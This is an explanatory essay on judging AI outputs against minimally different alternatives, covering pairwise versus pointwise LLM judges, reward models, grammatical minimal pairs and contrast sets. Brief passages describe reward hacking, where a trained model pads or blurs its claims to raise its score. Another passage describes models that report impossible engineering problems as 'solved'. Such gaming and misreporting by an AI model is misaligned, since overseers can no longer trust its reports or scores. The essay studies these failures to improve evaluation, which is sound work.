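# Judging AI Outputs Against Minimally Different Alternatives

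## What does it mean to judge an output against a near-copy?

A grader can score an AI system's output by itself or compare it with an alternative and decide which is better. Suppose a chatbot writes four paragraphs on the history of a railway. A grader who reads only that answer might give it 7 out of 10 because it is clear and on topic but a little thin. Now suppose someone copies the answer and changes only the opening year, from 1987 to 1887. Read by itself, the copy may well get a 7 too, since the prose is just as clear and the date is easy to miss. When the grader sees both versions side by side, the date is the only difference to judge. A grader who knows when the line opened will pick the right version, and one who doesn't will know to look up the date.

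In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on five language models acting as graders, and that change of year is one of their examples. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, answer 500 prompts, then made 2,400 altered versions of the answers, 516 of them altered harmlessly. On average, the graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time, and seeing both versions side by side did not solve the problem. Two years later, some of the same researchers built a similar test for newer models that read images as well as text, with edits as small as changing "15%" to "12%". In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found that side-by-side comparison caught the most errors and scoring one answer at a time caught the fewest, though in some settings the graders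 still missed over half. So the advantage in the railway example is real for some graders and some tasks, but the format alone does not guarantee it.

Absolute scoring, which many papers call pointwise scoring, means giving one output a score without showing the scorer an alternative. Relative scoring means judging an output by comparison with one or more alternatives, and it is called pairwise when there are two outputs. The distinction depends on what the scorer sees. A grader who marks an answer out of ten while looking at a model solution is scoring relatively, even though the result is a number. The model solution is then a reference answer, which is a fixed or sampled alternative against which outputs are compared. A researcher who collects two separate marks and subtracts one from the other has still used absolute scoring.

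### Any alternative, or a near-copy?

Anyone who decides to judge an output by comparison must also decide what to compare it with, but discussions of the subject often treat these two decisions as one. The alternative can be any other answer to the same prompt, or a version of the first answer with one thing changed.

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, gives a good example of the first kind: two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One poem is in tidy rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and has a joke about three seconds of memory. A reader who prefers the second may like the joke or may be tired of couplets, but the vote records only which poem won. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on human preferences uses pairwise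 choices, and most of the familiar examples are ordinary pairs like this one.

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one controlled respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. The usual way to make one is a counterfactual edit, a rewrite meant to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest as it was. If a grader's verdict changes between the two versions, the edited attribute is probably the cause. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training data in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. Labelled answers to different questions differ in many ways at once, so you can't tell from the labels which feature decided them. For each labelled answer, they had one model write a counterpart that should earn the opposite label, and kept it only if a second model agreed regardless of which answer came first. They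 then trained a small grader on the single answers and the pairs together. Its average score on six yes-or-no criteria (macro-F1, a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight) rose from 87.9 to 90.4. In use, that grader sees one answer at a time, so near-copies can help a system that does absolute scoring. This is one reason to treat the choice to use near-copies separately from the choice between absolute and comparative scoring.

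Another approach is to keep ordinary pairs and have the grader sort the differences between the answers. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two answers and label each one material or immaterial before choosing a winner. A difference is material if it concerns factual correctness, sound reasoning or an explicit instruction. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asked for them. With a minimal pair, whoever makes the edit has already done this sorting.

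Making a clean edit is harder than it sounds. *RM-Bench*, a 2024 test of preference-predicting models, began its chat section with 519 prompts. It had GPT-4o write a good answer to each and then induced the model to insert factual errors. Human checkers discarded every prompt where the good answer was wrong or the edit had failed to introduce an error, which left 183. Even a pair that passes inspection can contain an off-target change, meaning a change to anything other than the attribute the edit was meant to alter. Lambert's lecture has an example, probably by accident. The prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase, and only one of the two answers obeys. But the obedient answer also joins two statements with a comma where the other starts a new sentence. A model trained on many pairs like that could also learn something about punctuation.

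Near-copies also have a narrower use than ordinary alternatives. The railway comparison shows whether a grader notices a wrong date, but not whether the four paragraphs were worth reading, because both versions contain them. Whatever two items share, good or bad, doesn't affect the comparison, so each remaining difference matters more, including unintended ones.

### Pairs of answers and pairs of prompts

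The pairs so far have been output pairs, meaning two answers to one prompt. Other research uses input pairs, where researchers give one model two prompts and look at how its behaviour or internal workings change.

Output pairs are used in automated judging, reward modelling and preference training. An LLM judge is a language model asked to score or compare outputs, which developers use where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. A reward model is trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's answers. The model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Lambert worries that the reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotators' own tastes into a single number, and that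 developers then optimise hard against it.

Optimising hard for a score encourages reward hacking, which means raising the score without getting better at what it was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues had to guard against two forms of it while training their difference-finding model. The model earned reward when the differences it listed matched a checked reference list, so it could write one vague statement that matched several entries, or list dozens of differences so that some would match. They let each claim match at most one entry and cut off the list after a set number of claims.

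Model testing and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, both use input pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from visual reasoning. A model is given two pictures and a true sentence saying that one of them shows two chow dogs facing each other, alike in colour and pose. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. A model that can count should change its answer, while one that only reacts to dogs and matching colours will not. Gardner and colleagues call a test item together with its edited versions a contrast set.

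Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as almost the methodological opposite of adversarial examples, the better-known kind of altered input. An adversarial example changes the input so that the model's decision changes even though the correct answer stays the same. In a contrast set, the edit normally does change the correct answer, and a model fails by giving the same answer as before. Adversarial edits also target a model's weak spot, whereas Gardner and colleagues wanted experts in the task to write the edits without consulting any model. "Minimal pair" is the broader term, since the edit may or may not change the correct answer. For example, the 516 harmless rewrites that Doddapaneni and colleagues collected should not change a good grader's score, and nobody designed them to fool a particular grader.

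Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, rather than only its answer. They can run two nearly identical prompts through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a first idea of where in the network the difference appears. They also train simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property from the activations. For instance, researchers can use a probe to test whether the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, regardless of what the model writes.

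Whether a text is an input or an output depends on which model is under study. A chatbot's answer is an output of the chatbot and an input to the reward model that scores it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) treats answers as inputs, comparing a reward model's activations on the answer people chose with its activations on the one they rejected. The typical difference was tiny, between 0.002 and 0.008 depending on the reward model's training, and the paper concludes that mostly the same neurons handle both. That seems reasonable, though an average over many neurons can stay small even when a few of them differ a lot.

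### Linguistics, handwriting and roast pork

The phrase "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. "Sip" and "zip" are a minimal pair because they differ in only one sound and mean different things, which shows that *s* and *z* are separate units of sound in English. In the mid-twentieth century, linguists used such pairs to work out the sound systems of unfamiliar languages, swapping one sound at a time to see whether the meaning changed.

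Relative scoring has a separate history, in psychology. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, wanted to measure things that have no ruler, such as the excellence of handwriting. His starting point was that a person's impression of the same specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next. If specimens A and B have true positions *a* and *b* on a scale of excellence, his law reads

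*a* − *b* = *x* · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2*r*σ_Aσ_B)

Here *x* is how unevenly the votes split between A and B, in standard deviations of a normal curve. The two σ terms measure how much impressions of each specimen fluctuate, and *r* is the correlation between those fluctuations within a single comparison.

The correlation matters most for near-copies. Thurstone described two opposing influences on it. A judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as slightly better than usual, so their fluctuations move together, *r* is positive and much of the noise cancels out of the difference. But an unusually fine specimen can also make its neighbour look worse than it would alone. Then *r* is negative, and the comparison exaggerates the gap. Thurstone suspected that this contrast effect is strongest when the specimens have no other distracting differences, as in a minimal pair. He also thought it slight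 when the specimens lie close together on the scale, as near-copies often do. Both were conjectures, based partly on experience with lifted weights and shades of grey, and they give opposite predictions for near-copies.

The statistical model that reward modelling later adopted grew out of taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls coming to the subject through sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and do better with few samples at a time. The model he published with Terry in 1952 gives every item a score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess players in 1929. In Bradley and Terry's worked example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose diet one once in ten comparisons, and the second chose it seven times. The combined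 results give the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, a near-tie that hides how strongly the judges disagreed.

Bradley also noted that when the model fits badly, it is often because one item has a characteristic the others lack, which sways the judges whenever that item comes up. In work on AI judges, such a characteristic is called a distractor feature if it is irrelevant to the stated criterion. A confident tone is one example.

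### What a comparison removes and what it adds

Two recent experiments seem to support opposite advice about AI judges. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 pairs of replies that differed in how they used what a person had said earlier. In one pair, the user first insists on an online-only degree and later says that a hybrid course is fine. The good reply follows the update, while the bad one still considers only online courses. When five language models scored the replies one at a time, they put the good one ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they compared the replies directly, they picked the good one in 89.0% of pairs. Direct comparison broke many ties but also produced more mistakes, with the models picking the bad reply in 11% of pairs, compared with about 1% when they scored the replies separately.

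In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had rated below a rival and had them rewritten to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison, but in only 9% under absolute scoring, where each answer is scored separately. The judges were open models from 2024, and the rival answers came from different chatbots, so they were not near-copies. The researchers also tested pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in 2% to 7% when comparing them directly.

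Some winners chosen by comparison are unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers average scores within 0.4 points of each other on a ten-point scale, but still picked winners when asked to compare them. On many questions, the winner changed from one run to the next. Neither scoring nor comparison is always better. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between the two methods in how well models agreed with the reference labels, partly because many models gave every reply the same score.

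It is therefore more useful to ask, for a given judge, alternative and purpose, which errors the comparison removes and which it adds than to ask whether judges in general should score or compare.

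## Why can a comparison reveal what a single score hides?

A single score reflects both the quality a grader wants to measure and everything else that affects it. A well-written essay may lose marks because its subject is hard to follow. A second essay on the same subject would lose those marks too, so the difference between the two scores is a fairer measure of the writing than either score alone. The comparison helps more when the shared influence is larger, though it can still mislead.

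### Subtracting what two outputs share

Suppose a score is the sum of three parts:

*s* = *q* + *c* + *e*

Here *q* is the output's quality, *c* is an influence that a near-copy would share, such as the difficulty of the topic, and *e* is noise that affects each score separately. Let *c* vary from one item to the next with standard deviation σ, let *e* vary with standard deviation τ, and assume that neither depends on the other or on quality. With primes for the second output, the difference between two scores is

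*s* − *s*′ = (*q* − *q*′) + (*c* − *c*′) + (*e* − *e*′)

For two unrelated outputs, this difference varies around the true gap in quality with variance 2σ² + 2τ², because subtracting one independent quantity from another adds their variances. In a minimal pair, *c* and *c*′ are equal, so the middle bracket is zero and the variance falls to 2τ².

Suppose one output is 1 point better than another in true quality, with σ = 3 and τ = 1. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the difference in their scores is 18 + 2 = 20, so the standard deviation is about 4.5. If the errors follow a normal curve, the better output scores higher only 59% of the time. If the two are a minimal pair with the same quality gap and the same scorer, the variance is 2, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the better output scores higher 76% of the time.

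Thurstone's 1927 law gives the same result. Each score here has a variance of 10, and a pair shares 9 of it, so the correlation *r* in his formula is 0.9 and the square root term is √(10 + 10 − 18) = √2. The formula also covers edits that slightly disturb the shared influence. If *c* and *c*′ have a correlation of 0.9 instead of matching exactly, the variance of the difference rises from 2 to 3.8 and the better output wins 70% of the time, so a slightly careless edit loses about a third of the benefit.

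Now give the worse output a distractor feature worth 2 points, say a confident tone. Only one of the two outputs has it, so it doesn't cancel, and the gap that reaches the score is 1 − 2 = −1. For unrelated outputs, the chance of the right order drops from 59% to 41%. For the pair it drops from 76% to 24%. The pair is now more reliably wrong, for the same reason that it was more reliably right before: there is less noise to hide whatever difference remains. (Whether LLM judges fall for distractors more often when they compare is an empirical question, and a later section takes it up.)

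Repeating the measurement increases the contrast. Suppose the separate noise comes from the scorer's variation between runs, so that averaging many runs removes it. Unrelated outputs stay at 59%, because averaging doesn't remove the difference in topic. The pair approaches 100% without the distractor and 0% with it.

The scorer can rate each output separately, because subtracting one absolute score from the other still removes *c*, as long as *c* affects both by the same amount. Most research on grammar in language models works this way. The benefit comes from using a near-copy as the alternative.

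### How a message cancels

Researchers have worked out this argument most fully for grammar. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The result is an absolute score because the model processes each sentence on its own.

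In 2018 Marvin and Linzen used sentence probabilities to test language models' grammar with minimal pairs. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical version. The best-known collection of these pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 datasets and 67,000 pairs, according to Katz (2026), *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. One pair is "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

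It isn't obvious that a sentence's probability can be used to judge its grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical but a mistake people often make. A grammatical sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole is almost certainly rarer, so ranking the two by probability would put the ungrammatical sentence first.

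Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why pairs can work anyway. They treat a sentence as the product of two steps. A writer first has a message *m* to express, with probability P(*m*), and then puts it into words, either by the rules of the grammar (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string of words adds up all the ways it could have come about:

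P(string) = Σ P(string | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*)

The sum runs over every message and both values of *g*. To make it tractable, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. They also assume that errors occur with a small probability ε that hardly depends on the message, and that a writer who makes an error could do so in *K* ways.

A grammatical string then gets nearly all its probability from its own message, so P(good) ≈ P(*m*). An ungrammatical string has no message of its own. It gets its probability from slips in wording nearby messages, and if one of these dominates, P(bad) ≈ (ε/*K*) · P(*m*). Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

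log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ log *K* − log ε

The message term, log P(*m*), cancels, as *c* did before, leaving only the effect of the error. If the two sentences have different messages, log P(*m*) − log P(*m*′) stays in the difference and can easily outweigh that effect.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with eight strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People on Earth have more reason to mention one moon than several, so the messages these sentences express are not equally probable. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

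Although "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, the message doesn't cancel, because "The moon emerge" is also one slip away from "The moon emerges", whose message is much more common. Suppose, for illustration, that the one-moon message has a probability of 1 in 100, the several-moons message has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and this particular slip happens once in 50 sentences. "The moon emerge" then has a probability of about 1 in 5,000. That makes it fifty times less probable than "The moon emerges", as it should be, but twice as probable as "The moons emerge". The derivation rules this out by assuming that an ungrammatical string has no neighbour with a far more probable message than its partner's. In practice, whoever builds the pairs has to check this, because a one-letter difference doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

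### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from their model and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two language models for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B.

They predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. They found a strong positive correlation in every dataset they tried, including BLiMP. They also expected the correlation to weaken for looser pairs. They measured looseness as the distance between the two sentences in a separate model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and places similar meanings close together. The correlation generally fell as the distance grew. This is only modest support for the idea that the shared message causes the correlation, since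 near-identical sentences also share their length and most of their rare words. But the correlation does show that the two sentences in a pair share much of what determines their probabilities, which is enough for cancellation to work.

The next prediction was that, if the message cancels, the gap in log-probability within a pair should correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Hu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings of sentences that people had judged one at a time on a seven-point scale. They used 1,883 English pairs, mostly from a linguistics journal, and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, and dropped roughly the loosest quarter. The gaps were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened for looser pairs, as expected, but in Chinese it showed no clear sign of doing so. The researchers' possible explanations include a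 weaker meaning model for Chinese and less variation in the distance between paired sentences. Length or word frequency alone would be unlikely to reproduce human ratings, so this result is harder to explain away than the first.

Finally, they predicted that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. They pooled the English sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one, a figure that was 59% in the worked example. They tried five versions of the score, some corrected for length or word frequency. None got above 75%, while the models put about 80% of the intact pairs in the right order.

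Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner contrast because they report both figures for the same BLiMP sentences. They tested six open models with between one and nine billion parameters, using log-probability per token. A random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one 58% to 62% of the time, while within pairs the grammatical sentence outscored the ungrammatical one 75% to 80% of the time. Both calculations use the same scores and differ only in the pairing. These figures are close to the 59% and 76% of the worked example. If the errors were normal and every pair had the same true gap, they would mean that pairing removed about nine-tenths of the variance. This estimate is rough because real gaps vary from pair to pair.

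### Gaps with other causes

A clean pair shows that something in the edit changed the score, but identifying what takes a further step. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 50 ordinary sentences and several altered versions of each. In one sentence, John craves a glass of cold water. In the ungrammatical version he craves a glass of "water cold", and in two grammatical but strange versions he craves "cold tears" or "cold laptops".

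Nonsensical versions like "cold laptops" consistently lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical "water cold" did, and versions like "cold tears" lowered it by a comparable amount. If probability tracked grammar in particular, "water cold" should have caused the largest drop. Leivada and colleagues compare reading grammar from probability to judging the salt in a dish by the diner's face, since too much salt and too much oregano both produce a look of disgust.

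The result fits the account by Hu and colleagues. Swapping water for laptops changes the message, so the message no longer cancels out and their model also predicts a drop. The two groups disagree about what a researcher can conclude from a gap. Leivada and colleagues are right that the size of the gap doesn't reveal its cause, but in a well-made pair, whoever made the edit already knows what changed. The inference depends on that knowledge, so an unintended change undermines it.

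Models can also prefer the wrong sentence in a well-made pair. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) presents 1,444 pairs in which one sentence follows standard Ukrainian and the other departs from it in a single place. Nineteen models gave the standard sentence the higher probability in 95.1% of the pairs on subject-verb agreement, but in only 15.3% of those on the vocative case, the form a name takes when a speaker addresses someone. A speaker addressing a man named Oleh should say "Olezhe" in standard Ukrainian, but the models usually gave "Oleh" more probability.

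That is further from chance than the 24% in the distractor example. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since the vocative forms average about half a token longer and every extra token lowers the total. Dividing the total by the number of tokens raises the figure to 32.3%, still well below half. Much of the remaining shortfall seems to come from the training text. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on the vocative, and 56.0% after further training on Ukrainian, while its score on subject–verb agreement stayed at 100%.

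The derivation above assumes that errors are rare, which suggests how this could happen. If the "error" is what people commonly write, then log *K* − log ε no longer describes the gap, and the difference can change sign. The shared message still cancels, so the pair clearly shows which form is more common in the training text. That result is wrong only if the goal was to find out which form the standard prescribes.

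Babarytskyi and colleagues also tested relative scoring itself by showing each model both sentences, labelled with letters, and asking which was correct, once in each order. Ten of the nineteen models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs, mostly because they gave the same letter each time. One 12-billion-parameter model was consistent in only 19% of pairs, yet scored 84.6% when the researchers averaged its margin for the standard sentence over the two orders. They attributed the high score to the model's preference for a position.

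The 84.6% probably reflects some real sensitivity to the sentences, though too weak to overcome the position effect in a single presentation. If a preference for the first position adds a fixed amount to whichever sentence is there, it helps the standard sentence in one order and hurts it equally in the other, so averaging the two orders removes it. A model that responded only to position would therefore score around 50%.

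### Should a speaker need the comparison?

The dispute over these methods began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models whether single sentences were grammatical. The models' answers were inaccurate, unstable and biased towards yes, whereas people, they point out, judge their own language stably and accurately. Other researchers replied that the models did much better on pairs of sentences. The three objected, in a response quoted by Hu and colleagues, that a speaker who knows the grammar can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one next to it. If a model needs the comparison, that is "an inherent discrepancy from humans". They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a cut-off should separate good sentences from bad.

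Hu and colleagues argue that no such cut-off should exist, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. Grammatical sentences can be any length, and a sentence's probability approaches zero as it gets longer. So any ungrammatical string with a nonzero probability is more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences. A language model should also give ungrammatical strings some probability, because people write them. On this view, the comparison corrects for a limitation of the probability score, which also depends on how likely anyone is to express the message.

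I think this is a good defence of using pairs, but it doesn't answer the objectors' larger question. The model might distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences each time it processes one, or the distinction might exist only in the comparison. Probability can't settle this, because a sentence's probability always depends on its message as well as its grammaticality. A better test is to look for grammaticality in the model's activations while it processes a single sentence.

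Wang and colleagues trained a probe to do that, using 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and a copy of each damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token. On BLiMP, which has subtler errors, it scored a random grammatical sentence higher than a random ungrammatical one 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% to 62% for probability. So a good deal of information about grammar is available from single sentences. Pairing helped the probe too, raising its figures to between 80% and 88%. This gain was around half the gain for probability, as one would expect if the probe's score contains less of the shared influence.

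Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran a broader test on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe uses only the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences (a later section explains this method). They fitted it to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then applied it to all 67 BLiMP datasets, judging each sentence on its own against a fixed cut-off. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in the smallest model and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, one of the largest.

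In those percentages, a success meant beating a probe trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points, which doesn't require getting nearly every sentence right. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged about 67%. People judge single sentences much more accurately than that, at least as Dentella and colleagues describe their judgments.

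Li and Kim also checked whether their probe was only detecting probability. They refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. The largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 points. Moving from plausible to implausible test sentences lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on average. These controls address the worry about cold laptops fairly directly, without needing a matched partner for each sentence.

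The objection is therefore partly right, because larger models carry information about whether a single sentence is grammatical, even without a comparison. But this information is imperfect, and researchers need labelled examples to find it.

Comparing pairs is also usually more sensitive than scoring single sentences. Li and Kim's single-sentence probe was generally less accurate than paired probability. When they let the probe compare both sentences in each pair, its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of paired probability to 6.9 points above, and it did better in larger models. In nearly every model, the paired probe did better on the BLiMP datasets for some kinds of grammatical error, and paired probability did better on others. A model that fails a paired probability test on a rule may therefore still have information about that rule in its activations.

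## What do paired test items show that ordinary tests miss?

Grammatical minimal pairs work because both sentences express nearly the same message, so its effect cancels out when the two are compared. Researchers also edit test items to cancel out clues that let a model give the right answer for the wrong reason.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) studied natural language inference, among other tasks. The model is given two sentences and has to classify whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the first sentence is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" and the second is "The man has no glasses", so the answer is "contradiction". A model can get this right by comparing the sentences, or by using a simpler rule, such as answering "contradiction"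 whenever the second sentence contains "no". Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on the second sentences alone, and it was right 69% of the time, though it should have done no better than chance among three answers.

The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the data had writing habits. Gardner and colleagues point out that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in this collection's items where the second sentence follows from the first. Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. The test items therefore have the same word patterns as the training items, and a rule that exploits those patterns does well on the test.

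Suppose someone edits the first sentence about the man. If it says he is "without glasses", the second sentence follows. If it doesn't mention glasses, the second sentence neither follows nor contradicts it. Because the second sentence is the same in all three versions, a rule that uses only that sentence must give the same answer each time, so it gets one version right but never the whole set.

### Accuracy and consistency

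Gardner and colleagues turned this idea into a set of definitions. The pivot is the test item *x* from which the edits start. Its local decision boundary is the set of all inputs close to it, each with its correct answer:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Here *d* measures the distance between two inputs, and ε limits how far an input may be from the pivot. The definition includes every nearby input, not just those at a boundary, and a contrast set is a sample of these inputs. A model's consistency is the percentage of contrast sets on which it gets every item right. In practice, Gardner and colleagues had no formula for *d* and relied on experts to judge what counted as a small change.

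Consistency can be far below accuracy even if the model uses no shortcut. If a model gets 80% of items right and its errors fall at random, it gets all three items in a set right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A shortcut lowers consistency further, because a shortcut that gives the right answer on one version gives the wrong answer on another.

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested each with a model at or near the state of the art at the time. All ten models did worse on the edited items, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The datasets use different measures of success, so the figures below are best compared within each row.

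| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
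| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The UD English row has the clearest sign of a fixed rule. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Converted to counts, the percentages show that the parser got 97 of 150 original sentences and 69 of their edited versions right, but got both right in only 26 pairs. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both right in about 45. In 114 pairs it got exactly one sentence right, as it would if it always attached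 the phrase after "demanded talks" to the same word, regardless of what followed "with". A parser of this design had scored 95.7% on a standard test, although that test covers every word in a sentence and this one covers only a difficult kind of phrase.

The model may have scored lower on the edited items partly because they were harder. For four of the datasets, the researchers tested themselves on items that colleagues had edited, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. On film reviews they lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6, so difficulty explains very little of that drop. On Quoref they lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so difficulty could explain more of the drop there.

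The experts who wrote the edits had usually created the dataset too. A typical edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take 17 to 50 hours. The parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed a suitable change and the annotator had to mark up the grammar again. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating the harder edits, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer must usually be able to do the task. That argument is weaker now that language models can do many of these tasks. Zangooei and colleagues, for instance, had one model write their counterparts and another check them.

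### What a high score leaves open

Contrast sets can show that a model fails near some of the pivots, but not that it succeeds everywhere near them, because nobody can write and label every nearby input. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power" and point out that ordinary tests have the same limit. Adding an item to a set can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass, so measured consistency is an upper limit on what a fuller set would give. Consistency is therefore hard to compare across datasets with different set sizes, and BoolQ had nearly five edits per set while the others had one or two.

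The people who write the edits determine which failures a contrast set can reveal. For DROP, the editors added reasoning steps, reversed the meaning of part of a question ("shortest" to "longest") or changed the order of events. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 67.5 on added steps, 53.2 on reversed meanings and 47.3 on reordered events. The reported drop of 25.7 points from the original test therefore depends on the mix of edits. It would have been about 12 points if the editors had only added steps, and about 33 if they had only reordered events.

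### Changing one thing in a prompt

The systems in the table mostly chose a label or picked out a phrase. Today's models write whole replies and carry out long tasks, but researchers can still change one thing in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some of the problems had no valid answer because the stated load would collapse the beam or the stated speed would burst the disk. The right response to these was "cannot solve", but several models returned numbers and marked the problem "solved".

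In these problems, distance can be measured as the percentage by which a load or speed lies above or below the physical limit. Gardner and colleagues had no such measure. On one set of beams, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six loads that were 0.03% beyond collapse and all six that were 0.1% beyond. This places its boundary for those beams between the two values, though it accepted some larger overloads on other beams.

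Yang and Wang also gave Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, the same 40 impossible designs under two prompts. One prompt ended with a note about formatting, and the other with a reference sheet of the same length that gave the physical limit and stated whether the design was above or below it. Opus 5 rejected 19 designs with the note and 39 with the sheet. It changed its verdict on 20 designs, every time from acceptance to rejection.

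Each design appears under both prompts, so its difficulty affects both verdicts, and only the designs with a changed verdict carry information about the sheet. If the sheet made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 20 tosses all land the same way is

*P* = 2 × (1/2)²⁰ = 1/524,288 ≈ 0.0000019

The factor of 2 is there because all 20 could have gone in either direction. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. When verdicts change in both directions, it adds up the chances of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. In another experiment, Yang and Wang let Opus 5 decline each requested quantity separately instead of giving one status for the whole reply. It gained five rejections and lost one. Of the 64 ways six coin tosses can land, 14 are at least that lopsided, so *P* is 0.22 and the net gain of four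 could easily be luck.

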